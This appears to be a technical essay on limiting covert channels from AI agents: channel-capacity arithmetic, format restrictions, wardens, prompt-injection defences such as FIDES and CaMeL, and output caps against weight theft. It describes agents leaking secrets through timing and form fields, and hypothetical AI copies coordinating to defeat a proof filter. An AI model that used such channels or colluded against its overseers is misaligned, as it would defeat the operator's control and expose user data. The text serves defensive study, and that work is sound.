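Dividing one bit by the average duration can underestimate the rate when the durations differ widely. For pauses of one and two seconds, this shortcut gives 0.67 bits per second, which is close. But suppose an agent can refuse a request in 0.2 seconds or answer it in full in 10 seconds. The average duration is 5.1 seconds, so the shortcut gives 0.20 bits per second. The equation gives 0.42, about twice as much, because an efficient sender would refuse most of the time and give a full answer only about once in every 18 requests.

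Millen applied Shannon's method to covert channels in operating systems. *The Rainbow Books*, a series of US government publications on computer security, include a 1993 guide to covert channels that explains the procedure. In many systems, the time needed to send a 0 or a 1 depends on the previous signal. Millen therefore wrote one counting equation for each state of the channel:

$$N_0(t) = N_0(t-a) + N_1(t-c)$$

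$$N_1(t) = N_0(t-b) + N_1(t-d)$$

Here *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the times taken by the four possible transitions. As before, the defender assumes the counts grow by a constant factor, solves for the largest possible factor and takes its logarithm.

The 1993 guide works through an example from Secure Xenix, a version of the Unix operating system. One program sends a bit by filling a table of file records or leaving space in it, and another reads the bit by trying to open a file, which fails if the table is full. Based on the measured time of each operation, the channel's capacity is 47.6 bits per second. An agent could do the same with any shared resource that runs out, such as a daily allowance of web searches.

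### Delays and noise

Messages often wait in a queue before they reach the receiver, which blurs their timing. *Bits through Queues* (Anantharam and Verdú, 1996) calculates how much information still gets through when a server handles messages one at a time and takes a random amount of time on each. The sender controls when messages enter the queue, and the receiver sees when they leave.

If the handling times follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and long ones are rare, the capacity is 1/*e* natural units of information, or 0.53 bits, per average handling time. Timing alone can therefore carry 0.53 bits per second when the average handling time is one second, and 53 bits per second when it is 10 milliseconds. Anantharam and Verdú also showed that exponential handling times give the lowest capacity for a given average, so a queue with more regular handling times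 carries more information.

Noise can in principle remove a channel altogether. Millen illustrates this with a machine that has two states, 0 and 1. Any user can flip the state. The sender flips it or leaves it alone, and the receiver then reads it. If nobody else uses the machine, each reading carries one bit. If other users have made an odd number of flips, the receiver reads the wrong value. With *q* as the probability that this happens, the capacity per reading is:

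$$C = 1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

The capacity drops to 0.19 bits per reading when the other users reverse the signal a quarter of the time, and to zero when they reverse it half the time.

However, this protection disappears if the receiver knows what the other users did, because the receiver can then correct for their activity. The same would happen on a busy AI platform where the attacker runs many of the accounts. The noise may also disappear at night, when few people are using the system.

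The 1993 guide recommends ignoring noise and outside delays when estimating a channel's maximum rate. It reports that other activity on a system can reduce the rate by up to about 75%, which would make a leak take up to four times as long. Noise that the defender generates deliberately and no one else can predict is more dependable than noise from ordinary traffic.

### What rate is acceptable

The US Department of Defense tried to answer this question in its 1985 standard for secure computer systems, known as the Orange Book. The relevant section, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, gives three thresholds:

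- Rates above **100 bits per second** are high. Many computer terminals of the time ran at about this speed, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if secrets could leave as fast as a common device normally produced output.
- Maximum rates below **1 bit per second** are acceptable in most settings. Every system that handled several levels of classified information had some slow channels built deeply into its design, and removing them could be very expensive.
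- Systems should, where possible, be able to audit channels that may exceed **0.1 bits per second**. Auditing did not slow the system down, and it gave administrators a way to detect and respond to a serious leak.

The 1993 guide points out that no specific policy justified the figures of 1 and 0.1 bits per second, and recommends choosing limits according to the threat. In the first of its two examples, a system holds 10,000 satellite images of about two million bits each. A covert channel of 10,000 bits per second could leak about 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection, and an audit would probably catch anyone who used it for long. The guide considers this threat negligible.

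The second example is a system that creates 64-bit encryption keys, each of which lasts for an eight-hour session. A channel that carries 0.1 bits per second could leak a key in under 11 minutes. The guide suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second, so that each key expires before it can be fully leaked.

Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, rejected the idea of an acceptable leak rate for the most sensitive systems. They argued that many applications should tolerate no leakage, even through slow channels, and called for fundamental changes to the design of such systems.

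The 1985 thresholds are a poor fit for agents because an agent may run for weeks. The table compares how much data each rate allows in one eight-hour session and in 30 days of continuous work.

| Rate | Eight hours | 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | 2.9 million bits | 259 million bits |
| 1 bit per second | 28,800 bits | 2.6 million bits |
| 0.1 bits per second | 2,880 bits | 259,200 bits |

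At 0.1 bits per second, an agent could leak about 1,000 encryption keys of 256 bits in a month. Operators also run many copies of the same agent. A thousand copies, each leaking 1 bit per second, could send out the 10 MB customer database from the earlier example in about 22 hours.

A defender can instead start from the leak budget and calculate the output rate it allows. If an agent must not leak more than 128 bits in 30 days, its average rate has to stay below 0.00005 bits per second, or about one bit every 5.6 hours. A single yes-or-no answer every six hours would use nearly the whole budget. At such low rates, counting total bits is more practical than measuring bits per second.

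The Orange Book's thresholds also apply to each channel separately. The 1993 guide explains that a sender may be able to use several channels at once, in which case the defender should add their rates, though the Orange Book did not require this. Ten channels of 0.9 bits per second would each fall below the threshold of 1 bit per second, but together they could carry 9 bits per second.

Auditing is also less reassuring than the 1985 text implies. The guide warns that covert signals can look identical to ordinary operations in the logs, and that a sender can encrypt the message so an auditor can't read it. Agents make this problem worse because their normal work consists of long sequences of searches and file edits.

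### Looking for channels nobody has listed

The log₂ N bound applies only to the channels the defender has counted, which is a serious weakness. If the support agent in the earlier example could also change its profile picture, the 51-bit limit per ticket would be wrong, even though the arithmetic was correct.

Shared-resource analysis, which Richard Kemmerer proposed in 1983, is a systematic way to search for overlooked channels. As the 1993 guide describes it, the analyst lists every operation users can perform and every system property those operations can read or modify. A property that one party can modify and another can read may be a channel.

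Suppose two agents work for rival customers on the same platform and should not be able to communicate. In this simplified table, R means an operation reads a property, and M means it modifies the property.

| Operation | Next ticket number | Searches left today | Agent's private notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a ticket | R, M | | |
| Search the web | | R, M | |
| Save a note | | | M |
| Read a note | | | R |

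The analyst then looks for indirect routes. If saving a note changes a counter on a dashboard that the other agent can see, the analyst adds another R to the notes column of the table. On large systems, this step can reveal channels that are not obvious from any single operation.

Next, the analyst examines each column that contains both an R and an M. Some are harmless because the two parties are already allowed to communicate, because the sender and receiver are the same, or because the receiver learns nothing useful. In this example, the notes column is harmless as long as each agent can read only its own notes and the dashboard doesn't exist. The other two columns are potential channels.

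Finally, the analyst checks whether someone could use each potential channel in practice. To receive a bit through the ticket numbers, the second agent opens one ticket, waits, and opens another. If the numbers are consecutive, the first agent opened no tickets in between, but a gap may mean that it opened one to send a 1. The guide describes the same weakness in operating systems that number programs in sequence, where it could carry 10 to 500 bits per second. Assigning the numbers at random makes the channel negligible.

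The result is only as complete as the list of operations. The 1993 guide compares an analysis of Secure Xenix based on its reference manuals with an automated analysis of its source code. Analysts using the manuals missed about half of the relevant operations for one of the three properties examined, and a third for another. A related method that used the source code found more, but took two programmer-years of skilled work by hand.

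Automated tools can also raise many false alarms. In one secure system, a tool flagged 68 possible information flows, of which only 14 led to covert channels. In a program of about 20 lines, another tool flagged 117 flows as illegal, and all but one were false alarms. An analyst who has to dismiss so many warnings may also dismiss a real one.

A stronger approach is to prove that no information flows at all. A system has this property, called noninterference, if deleting everything the sender did would not change the outputs the receiver sees. A proof would cover even channels that nobody had thought of, if they exist in the mathematical model of the system. But the model may leave out details of the real software and hardware, and according to the guide, such proofs are impractical for large systems.

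All of this is harder for an agent with open-ended tools. An operator usually has only the documentation for an outside service, and that kind of source missed half the operations in Secure Xenix. The service's owner can also add a feature at any time. If the agent can browse the web, it may be able to affect a public download counter or the order of items on a "most viewed" page, which anyone can read. If it can write and run its own programs, it can create new operations after the analyst has finished the list.

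AgenticOS removes general-purpose operations. An agent must declare in advance what it needs, and the system provides only those functions. The analyst therefore has a finite list to examine, but the functions can still combine in unexpected ways. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, an agent fetches data, summarises it, writes the summary into a document and uploads the document. Each step is permitted, but together they can leak sensitive data. The researchers leave a proof that such combinations are safe to future work, and acknowledge that fully verifying an agent's behaviour against its declaration remains difficult.

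An operator can therefore trust a count much more for an agent with six fixed tools than for one with a web browser and a command line. For the second agent, the count still helps the operator find large channels, but the total isn't a guaranteed maximum.

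## Restricting the form of an agent's answers

A format restriction lowers the number of bits an agent can send by leaving it less choice within each answer.

### Counting the bits in a form

Suppose a company has an agent review confidential code and report each bug to an outside contractor. For each report, the agent fills in a form by choosing one of 5 severities, one of 12 categories and one of 2,000 line numbers. There are 5 × 12 × 2,000 = 120,000 possible reports, so by the log₂ N bound each report carries at most 16.9 bits.

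| Field | Possible values | Bits at most |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 5 | 2.3 |
| Category | 12 | 3.6 |
| Line number | 2,000 | 11.0 |
| All three fields | 120,000 | 16.9 |
| Comment of 200 characters | 95²⁰⁰ | 1,314 |

With the three fields alone, the agent would need 16 reports to send a 256-bit key. If the contractor asked for a 200-character comment box and got it, a single report could hold five keys, because basic English text uses 95 characters, which carry 6.57 bits each. Tightening the other fields would then be pointless, since removing all three would cut the total by only about 1%. If the box accepted any of the roughly 150,000 characters in Unicode, the standard that covers the world's scripts, the comment alone could carry about 3,400 bits.

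Without the comment box, the line number accounts for most of the bits in the report. The company could have the agent name a block of 50 lines instead, which leaves 40 possible values and lowers the report to 11.2 bits. The contractor then has to search 50 lines for each bug.

Number fields need a maximum and a fixed precision. An integer field with no maximum can hold any secret, because a long enough number can encode a whole file. A standard floating-point number takes up 64 bits, so four of them have room for a 256-bit key. Lists need a maximum length too. If one report can describe ten bugs, it can carry up to 169 bits.

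The text format used for the form can add bits that the table leaves out. JSON, a common format for structured data, allows fields in any order, and three fields have six possible orders, which adds 2.6 bits. It also allows any number of spaces between fields, which adds an unlimited number of bits. Trusted software should therefore read the values from the agent's answer and write a new message with them, instead of forwarding the agent's text.

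### From yes or no to rewritten text

A **yes-or-no answer** suits a decision the operator can define in advance, such as whether a document contains personal data. It carries one bit, or 1.6 if the agent can also refuse. The receiver gets no reasons, so mistakes are hard to spot. A receiver who needs more detail will ask more questions, and each answer adds to the total number of bits sent.

A **choice from a list** suits sorting and routing. Someone other than the agent has to write the list, because an agent that writes it can put a message in the options. Lists fail when none of the options fits. Designers often respond by adding "other, please specify", which lets the agent write free text again.

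A **bounded number** suits ratings, quantities and times. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) uses one in a shopping agent that considers customer reviews. A separate model reads each review and gives it two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and the other for its relevance. Together, the scores carry at most 6.9 bits. The shopping agent receives only the median of each score and the number of reviews, so one dishonest review usually has little effect when there are many.

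Needless precision in a number field gives an agent more room to leak information or send covert signals. A score from 0 to 10 can carry about 3.5 bits in whole numbers, but about 10 bits in hundredths. Even short numbers can be harmful in large quantities, since a model trained on another model's numbers can pick up some of that model's traits.

A **template** for routine letters is a fixed text with blanks, such as "Your refund of £__ will arrive on __". If a shop has 16 templates, refunds in whole pounds up to £500 and 30 possible dates, each letter can carry about 18 bits. This limit no longer holds if the agent has to fill a blank with free text, such as a name or address, so the shop can have ordinary software copy those details from the customer's record.

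**Free text rewritten by a trusted component** suits explanations and summaries that no template could cover. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a related design, in which the component that can take actions reads only standardised summaries of the original documents or fields extracted from them. The design does not require this standardisation to be perfect.

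Rewriting an agent's answer can remove a signal that depends on exact wording, but a faithful rewrite preserves a signal carried by the meaning, such as the choice of which of two true facts to mention. The defender also has no short list of possible answers to count, so can only use the length of the text to bound how much information it could leak. If the rewriter is a language model, it may also follow instructions contained in the text.

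### Removing the agent's free choice

A canonical form is a rule that allows only one way to write each meaning. In the bug report, for example, software can sort ten bugs by line number before sending them. Without sorting, the agent could choose any of 3.6 million orders, so sorting removes up to 21.8 bits, and the contractor loses nothing.

Checking the answer can remove much more of an agent's capacity to send hidden information. Suppose an agent has to find the prime factors of a large number and list them in ascending order. Only one list is correct, and software can check it by multiplying the factors and confirming that each is prime. The answer may be hundreds of bits long, but the agent can only choose whether to answer correctly or fail, which conveys one bit.

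Most answers can be only partly checked. Suppose a trusted test can confirm a bug's line number, and a reviewer would accept either of two severities and either of two categories. The agent can then choose among four acceptable reports. If the software replaces every unacceptable report with the same failure notice, the agent has five options and controls 2.3 bits instead of 16.9.

In *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a canonical form on an agent that reads incident records and routes each to one of 16 destinations. The records also contained a private detail that was not needed for routing. A manipulated agent revealed that detail in all 8,192 test messages while routing almost as accurately as an honest one.

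Pandey and colleagues then determined which destination the receiver would have read from each message, and replaced the message with a standard wording for that destination. The receiver's decisions stayed the same. When the destination is correct, the standard message is the same whatever the private detail is, so only routing errors can reveal the detail. They proved that if the detail is a yes or no, and both are equally likely within each destination, the remaining leak in bits per message is at most twice the error rate. With errors in 1.4% of messages, that limit is 0.028 bits per message.

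The bound on leaked information holds even if the sender and receiver share a secret key. But it rises with the error rate, so an agent that misroutes 10% of incidents on purpose could leak up to 0.2 bits per message. The operator therefore has to keep checking the agent's accuracy.

### Active wardens

Network engineers developed this approach to stop covert channels in internet traffic. Researchers who study hidden messages call whoever watches the channel a warden. A passive warden only reads the messages, while an active warden alters them.

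Fisk and colleagues (2002), in *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, designed an active warden for a network firewall. They concentrated on TCP/IP, the rules that computers use to exchange data over the internet, because those rules define what each part of a message means. For example, the rules reserve some bits in a packet for future use. Receivers ignore those bits, so a warden can set them to zero without affecting delivery.

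Fisk and colleagues called their target Minimal Requisite Fidelity, the level of accuracy that is acceptable to users but destroys covert communication. Finding that level is much harder for an image than for a network packet, because no standard defines which details of an image matter to the viewer. Free text has the same problem, but a form with typed fields is more like a packet.

A warden that removes only known hiding places can miss others. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2021) describes covert channels that automatically adjust to get past filters. Rebuilding each message from checked values is more reliable, because nothing from the original gets through unless the form has a field for it.

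A warden can also add random errors. Li and Craver (2011) found in *A square-root law for active wardens* that the number of errors needed to disrupt a hidden channel with no secret key grows no faster than the square root of the length of the cover. Making a long cover 100 times longer would therefore require at most about ten times as many errors. The result does not apply to agents that share a key, for which the canonical form in Pandey and colleagues' experiment gives a firmer guarantee.

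Some recent designs for agents include a similar step. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), a model can propose a value such as a file path, but trusted code converts it to a standard form, checks it against a trusted copy of the project, and then releases it for use in one particular field. This removes the choice between spellings of the same path and limits the agent to files that exist. Zhao and colleagues' AgenticOS likewise has a gateway that checks every field of a message against a schema.

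### Question-answering AI with few possible answers

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) considered similar restrictions for AI systems much more capable than people. In *Thinking inside the box*, they analysed an "Oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous, since people act on its answers. An operator can restrict it further by making it choose from a short list of answers prepared in advance.

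In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to get long answers from a hypothetical hostile AI through one-bit replies. The operator asks for a mathematical proof, and the AI gives its proof to a filter, which checks it and tells the operator only whether it is valid. The filter always replies after exactly ten minutes, so the AI can't signal through timing.

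The operator then repeats the process with a new copy of the AI each time:

1. The operator asks for a proof of length 1, then length 2, and so on until a copy succeeds.
2. The operator asks for a proof of that length that begins with 0. If the copy fails, the operator asks for one that begins with 1.
3. The operator fixes each later digit in the same way until the whole proof is known.

This takes about two questions for each bit of the proof. The result should be the shortest proof the AI can find, or the first in numerical order if several are equally short. A commenter on the post described the aim as taking away "all degrees of freedom besides correctness".

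Christiano also described a faster version that adds random requirements until only one proof satisfies them all. The filter can then release that proof in full, because the AI has no alternative to send. He estimated that about 80 questions would be enough for a proof a trillion symbols long.

The filter can confirm a proof but can't confirm that none exists, so an AI can steer the search towards a longer proof by pretending to find no short one. A search of 2,000 questions gives it 2,000 chances to do so. Christiano originally argued that no copy would do this, because the operator would destroy any copy that failed. Commenters replied that the copies might coordinate without communicating, with some sacrificing themselves so that the final proof served all of them. Christiano later added a note to the post saying that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

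The same difficulty arises when an operator asks an ordinary agent for the earliest bug in a file. The operator can test whether the reported bug is real, but the agent may have skipped an earlier one. The answer is canonical only if the operator can check both that it is correct and that no other answer should have been given instead.

### Typed results in agent systems

Agents often read emails and web pages written by strangers. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in this material to make the agent do something its user did not ask for, such as forwarding private files. Typed results, such as a true-or-false value or a choice from a list, reduce the risk because they cannot contain an instruction.

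Many of these defences build on the Dual LLM pattern, which Willison described in 2023. One model, the planner, decides which tools to use but does not receive untrusted text. A second, quarantined model processes the untrusted text but cannot use tools.

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, adds labels that record whether data is trustworthy and who may see it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, explain how it would handle a request to check three emails and add any meeting they mention to the calendar:

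1. The software fetches the emails and stores them in a variable, a named container that the planner can refer to but not read.
2. The quarantined model reads the emails and answers true or false to whether they contain a meeting request.
3. The planner reads that one-bit answer.
4. If the answer is true, the quarantined model puts the meeting details in another variable, and the planner passes it unread to the calendar tool.

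A malicious email can therefore influence the planner's decision by only one bit, although it can still affect what the calendar entry says. FIDES ranks types by how much information they can carry, from true-or-false values to choices from a list to free text. An operator can let a true-or-false value from an untrusted email trigger an action while refusing free text from the same email.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with simulated attacks. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and compared FIDES with a basic agent. The table shows how many tasks each completed when there was no attack.

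| Tasks | Basic agent, no security checks | Basic agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The checks stopped every attack that Costa and colleagues judged to be real, while 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent, which lacked them. FIDES recovered some of the lost usefulness in every area except travel. With o1, a stronger OpenAI model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

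These scores reflect the labels, the hidden variables and the security checks, but not typed results. Costa and colleagues left typed results out of the version they tested because most AgentDojo tasks did not need them.

CaMeL, another 2025 system, has the planner write a short program before it sees any untrusted data. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that an interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. A policy then allows or blocks each tool call. CaMeL's plan cannot change in response to tool results, whereas a FIDES planner can choose to read a variable and accept tighter restrictions afterwards. *Twin Agent* (2026) notes that planning in advance can be less suitable for long tasks such as software engineering, where an agent has to keep revising its approach.

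Estimates of how much these defences reduce task performance vary. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL blocks nearly all AgentDojo attacks while performing tasks about as well as an undefended agent. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, say that defences such as FIDES and CaMeL reduce task completion by up to 30%. But they argue that this comparison is unfair, because an undefended agent in real use would have to ask a person to approve each risky action.

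Kolluri and colleagues counted the tasks that agents could finish without human approval. Their system, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES by telling the planner about the security rules, so it can choose a plan that complies with them. With OpenAI's o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of tasks without human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for a basic agent.

Jacob and colleagues tested typed results by allowing only whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list to pass from the quarantined model to the planner.

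| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, typed results | Successful attacks, undefended | Successful attacks, typed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The shopping and calendar agents needed only scores and meeting times, so the restriction didn't hurt their performance. The bug-fixing agent did much worse because, instead of the bug report, it received a bug category, the expected scale of the repair and a list of suspicious sections of code. Jacob and colleagues attribute the drop to the missing explanation in ordinary language.

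A form strict enough to stop an injected instruction can still leak a secret. The bug-fixing form has 52 categories and three scales of repair, which together carry about 7 bits. It also lists sections of code, each described by a file number, one of eight roles, a first line and a last line. In a project with 1,000 files of 2,000 lines each, that is about 35 bits per section, so a list of eight sections can hold a 256-bit key. Jacob and colleagues set a small maximum length for lists, and an operator worried about leaks would need to base that maximum on the leak budget.

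FIDES and CaMeL also assume that the planner's model is trustworthy, so they are not designed to stop a misaligned planner. Costa and colleagues add that an observer may learn something from the order of an agent's tool calls, and that their guarantee does not cover timing or message length. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) assumes instead that the model may be working with an attacker. The agent has to submit its actions as code, and the system rejects code that would send private data somewhere it isn't allowed to go.

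### What restricted formats cost in accuracy

Requiring a set format may make a model less likely to find the right answer, even when the format has room for it. Tam and colleagues reported in 2024 that models did worse on reasoning tasks when they had to answer in a set format. Later studies have tried to identify the cause.

Operators usually ask for the format in the prompt. They can also enforce it through constrained decoding, in which software blocks every token that would break the format. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) gives a hypothetical example of a mistake this could cause. A model starts to write "89,000" in a field that does not allow commas. When the software blocks the comma, the model might continue with the wrong digits and produce "890000".

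*The Format Tax* (2026) compared structured answers with free-form ones. For most combinations of open-weight model, task and format, structure reduced accuracy, even when the model was merely asked for a format and the software didn't block tokens that would break it. Recent closed models lost almost no accuracy.

*Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that blocking tokens is harmless, and offers a proof for cases where the prompt and the expected format stay the same. This is compatible with much of *The Format Tax*, because asking a model for JSON may reduce its accuracy before the software blocks any tokens. The papers still disagree about the blocking itself, which *The Format Tax* describes as a second source of error.

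Small models have the most difficulty with restricted forms. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that a model with fewer than 3 billion weights may put a wrong answer in a valid form, because the form leaves no space to work through the problem. Software that checks only the format would accept that answer.

*The Format Tax* found that letting models reason freely before filling in the form restored most of the lost accuracy. *JSONSchemaBench* instead puts the reasoning inside the form, in a field that comes before the answer.

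A reasoning field is as much of a leak risk as the comment box in the bug report, because both are free text. Trusted software has to remove it before the form leaves the protected system. If the model reasons in a separate step, the operator has to keep that text inside too. The bug report then carries at most 16.9 bits, however long the model reasons. The model's response time could still be a signal, but the operator can remove it with a fixed reply time like the one in Christiano's proposal.

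### Harmful answers within the limit

An answer with very few bits can still do serious damage. An agent that approves payments may send only one bit per payment, but a wrong approval could cost millions of pounds. An agent that sorts hospital referrals could mark an urgent case as routine. Both answers fit the permitted format, and a stricter format would not prevent either.

An outsider can also cause a harmful answer without passing on any instructions. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could persuade the quarantined model to fill in the form with misleading values. In the bug-fixing example, this might send the agent to the wrong file.

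The operator can reduce this risk by considering the worst result of each option before adding it to the form. For example, the operator could let a payments agent answer "pay" or "hold for review" for small amounts, but only "hold for review" for large ones. When the operator can't restrict a decision in this way, someone has to check the agent's answers.

A truthful answer can be harmful too. For example, a single bit is enough to reveal whether a named customer is ill, so the operator has to block such questions.

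## Reducing how much output users need

Restricted forms of output suit narrow tasks, but people who use a chat service or a coding assistant need paragraphs and programs. If the operator caps output below what they need, the service stops working for them. The operator therefore has to find ways to serve the same customers with fewer bits before lowering the cap.

Ryan Greenblatt made the case for doing this in 2024, in the upload-limit proposal from Redwood Research.

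### A model's output over its lifetime

Greenblatt compared the size of a model's weights with the total size of everything the model writes before its developer replaces it. If the weights are larger, a cap on output can let every answer through and still stop a thief from getting a full copy of the weights.

If a company expected its best model to process vastly more tokens in use than in training, it would usually do better to spend more on training a stronger model. Greenblatt therefore expected the number of tokens processed in use to be at most 10 to 100 times the number processed in training, and perhaps much less.

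Greenblatt also assumed "Chinchilla scaling", a rule of thumb that training uses compute best with about 20 tokens of text per weight. Under this rule, a model with 1 trillion weights trains on 20 trillion tokens. If it later wrote that many tokens, at about 2 bytes each, its output would total 40 TB, while its weights would take up 1 or 2 TB. But Greenblatt hoped that compression could reduce each token to 0.1 bits, which would shrink the output to 250 GB.

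The rule fits a company's best model better than its cheaper ones. Developers train the cheaper models on more text than the rule implies, and those models answer far more requests, so their output can be many times larger than their weights.

Greenblatt imagined a GPT-6 with 100 TB of weights, 100 times the size assumed for GPT-4. If it wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people, it would produce 800 trillion tokens. At 0.1 bits per token, these would take up 10 TB, a tenth as much as the weights.

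Greenblatt gave the proposal a 25% chance of cheaply ensuring that nobody could extract the weights without defeating the data centre's physical security. He gave a 60% chance that compression and upload limits would be a useful defence without such a guarantee. Greenblatt, who is not a security expert, named the ratio of generated tokens to weights as the main uncertainty.

### Traffic in 2025 and 2026

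In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Roy Rinberg, lead author of the verification study described earlier, estimated that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model is also about 1 TB. Rinberg started the traffic estimate from the roughly 1 trillion tokens a day handled in November 2025 by OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models. Rinberg counted these tokens as 500 GB, although at 2 bytes each they come to 2 TB, and assumed that about half were output, which is probably far too many. These errors roughly cancel out, so 1 TB a day is a reasonable round number for that time.

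Traffic has grown greatly since then. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports a 46-fold increase in weekly tokens, from 5.4 trillion in the first week of December 2025 to 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026. Google's models processed about 22 billion tokens a minute for outside developers in July, according to Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), and nearly 32 billion by October, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026).

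Most of these tokens are not output. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* explains that headline totals mostly reflect computing effort. The totals include everything a model reads, and an agent rereads its instructions, files and earlier results at each step. OpenRouter found that input made up 99% of agents' tokens in October 2026. The average agent request used 86,200 tokens, so only about 860 were output.

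Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* uses three ratios of input to output, one for general use and two for agents. The table applies them to Google's October rate, counting each output token as 2 bytes.

| Input tokens per output token | Output tokens a day | Text a day |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (general use) | 5.1 trillion | 10 TB |
| 25 (agents) | 1.8 trillion | 3.5 TB |
| 128 (agents, long context) | 0.36 trillion | 0.7 TB |

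Model sizes have not grown as Greenblatt imagined. The comment on Rinberg's post that put frontier models at 1 to 10 TB also cited a figure of 6 trillion weights for Grok 5 and a February 2026 report in which Anthropic described its weights as "multi-terabyte".

If one top model writes a tenth of Google's output for developers over six months, it produces about 65 TB, based on the middle row of the table. That is 6 to 65 times the size of the weights. Tenfold compression would reduce it to 6.5 TB, which is still larger than a 1 TB model. A thief can compress the weights too, so a lifetime guarantee looks unrealistic for most models with many users. It is more plausible for a model with few users, such as one a company keeps for its own researchers.

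The growth in traffic also overstates the problem, because much of the traffic goes to open-weight models, which need no protection because anyone can download them. These models handled 78% of OpenRouter's tokens in late November 2026.

For a popular closed model, an output cap mainly delays theft. Rinberg distinguishes thefts that finish before anyone can react, thefts that take days or weeks, and thefts so slow that the model is out of date by the end. Slowing a theft from hours to days gives the company's security team a chance to stop it.

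### Sending only what a weaker model cannot predict

Much of what a strong model writes is easy to guess. After "Thank you for your", a much weaker model can assign a high probability to the right next word. Greenblatt's scheme saves bandwidth by placing the same weak model on both sides of the boundary. The weak model can be any model whose theft would do little harm, such as one that is already public.

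1. A user's question reaches an outer data centre, which gives it an ID number and passes it to an inner data centre.
2. The strong model, which exists only in the inner data centre, writes the answer.
3. The inner data centre compresses the answer using the weak model's predictions, and sends out the compressed bits and the ID number.
4. The outer data centre uses its own copy of the weak model to recover the exact text, then sends it to the user.

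The output cap applies to the link between the two data centres. The longer, decompressed text exists only outside, where there are no secret weights.

The compression method is arithmetic coding, which turns a whole message into one number between 0 and 1. The sender divides this range among the possible first tokens, giving each a share equal to its predicted probability. The sender then keeps only the actual token's share, divides it among the possible second tokens in the same way, and continues to the end of the message.

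Suppose the user asks for the capital of Australia, and the strong model answers with three tokens: "It", "is", "Canberra". For the last token, the weak model assigns a probability of 60% to "Sydney" and 25% to "Canberra".

| Token | Weak model's probability | Cost in bits | Range after this token |
|---|---|---|---|
| It | 50% | 1.00 | 0 to 0.5 |
| is | 90% | 0.15 | 0 to 0.45 |
| Canberra | 25% | 2.00 | 0.27 to 0.3825 |

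The sender can now transmit any number in the final range. The binary digits 0101 represent 0.3125, which lies inside it, so four bits are enough. Naming three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 would take 50 bits.

The receiver reverses the process. The number 0.3125 lies in the share for "It", so the first token is "It". The receiver gives this token to its own weak model, gets the same probabilities for the second token as the sender did, and finds that 0.3125 lies in the share for "is". Repeating the step gives "Canberra". A real message would also include an end marker.

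A token with predicted probability *q* takes −log₂ *q* bits to encode. If the weak model had assigned "Canberra" a probability of one in a thousand, the word would have taken about ten bits instead of two. Rounding up to a whole number of bits adds at most two bits to the entire message, which hardly matters for a long answer.

If the strong model chooses tokens with probabilities *P* and the weak model predicts probabilities *Q*, the average cost per token is the cross-entropy:

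$$H(P,Q) = -\sum_x P(x)\,\log_2 Q(x)$$

For example, suppose the strong model answers "yes" 90% of the time and "no" otherwise. If the weak model predicts exactly these probabilities, each answer takes 0.47 bits on average, which is the entropy of the answer. The average rises to one bit if the weak model gives both answers equal probability, and to three bits if it swaps the two probabilities. A better weak model therefore saves bandwidth, but the operator has to be willing to lose that model.

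In an early test for Greenblatt's proposal, Fabien Roger trained small models to imitate larger ones that always chose their most likely token, and compressed the larger models' answers to less than one bit per token. Greenblatt thought this approach alone was unlikely to reach 0.1 bits per token, and suggested also training the strong model to write more predictable answers.

### Compressing real answers

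*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tested compression on text from real chatbot conversations. The shared predictor was Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 7 billion weights. It compressed the chatbots' answers to 18% of their original size.

They then sorted the conversations into topics, such as programming and creative writing, and trained an adapter for each of ten topics. With the right adapter, the ratio fell to 0.09. Programming improved the most, from 0.28 to 0.10.

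In practice, software has to choose the adapter, and it can do so from the user's question alone. It picked the right topic only 55% of the time, but the average ratio was still 0.10, because even an adapter for the wrong topic improved the predictions.

These ratios assume an original size of about 2 bytes per token. Ordinary English text takes up roughly twice as much space, so the ratios would be roughly half as large if measured against a text file. A ratio of 0.09 is about 1.5 bits per token, 15 times the figure Greenblatt had hoped for.

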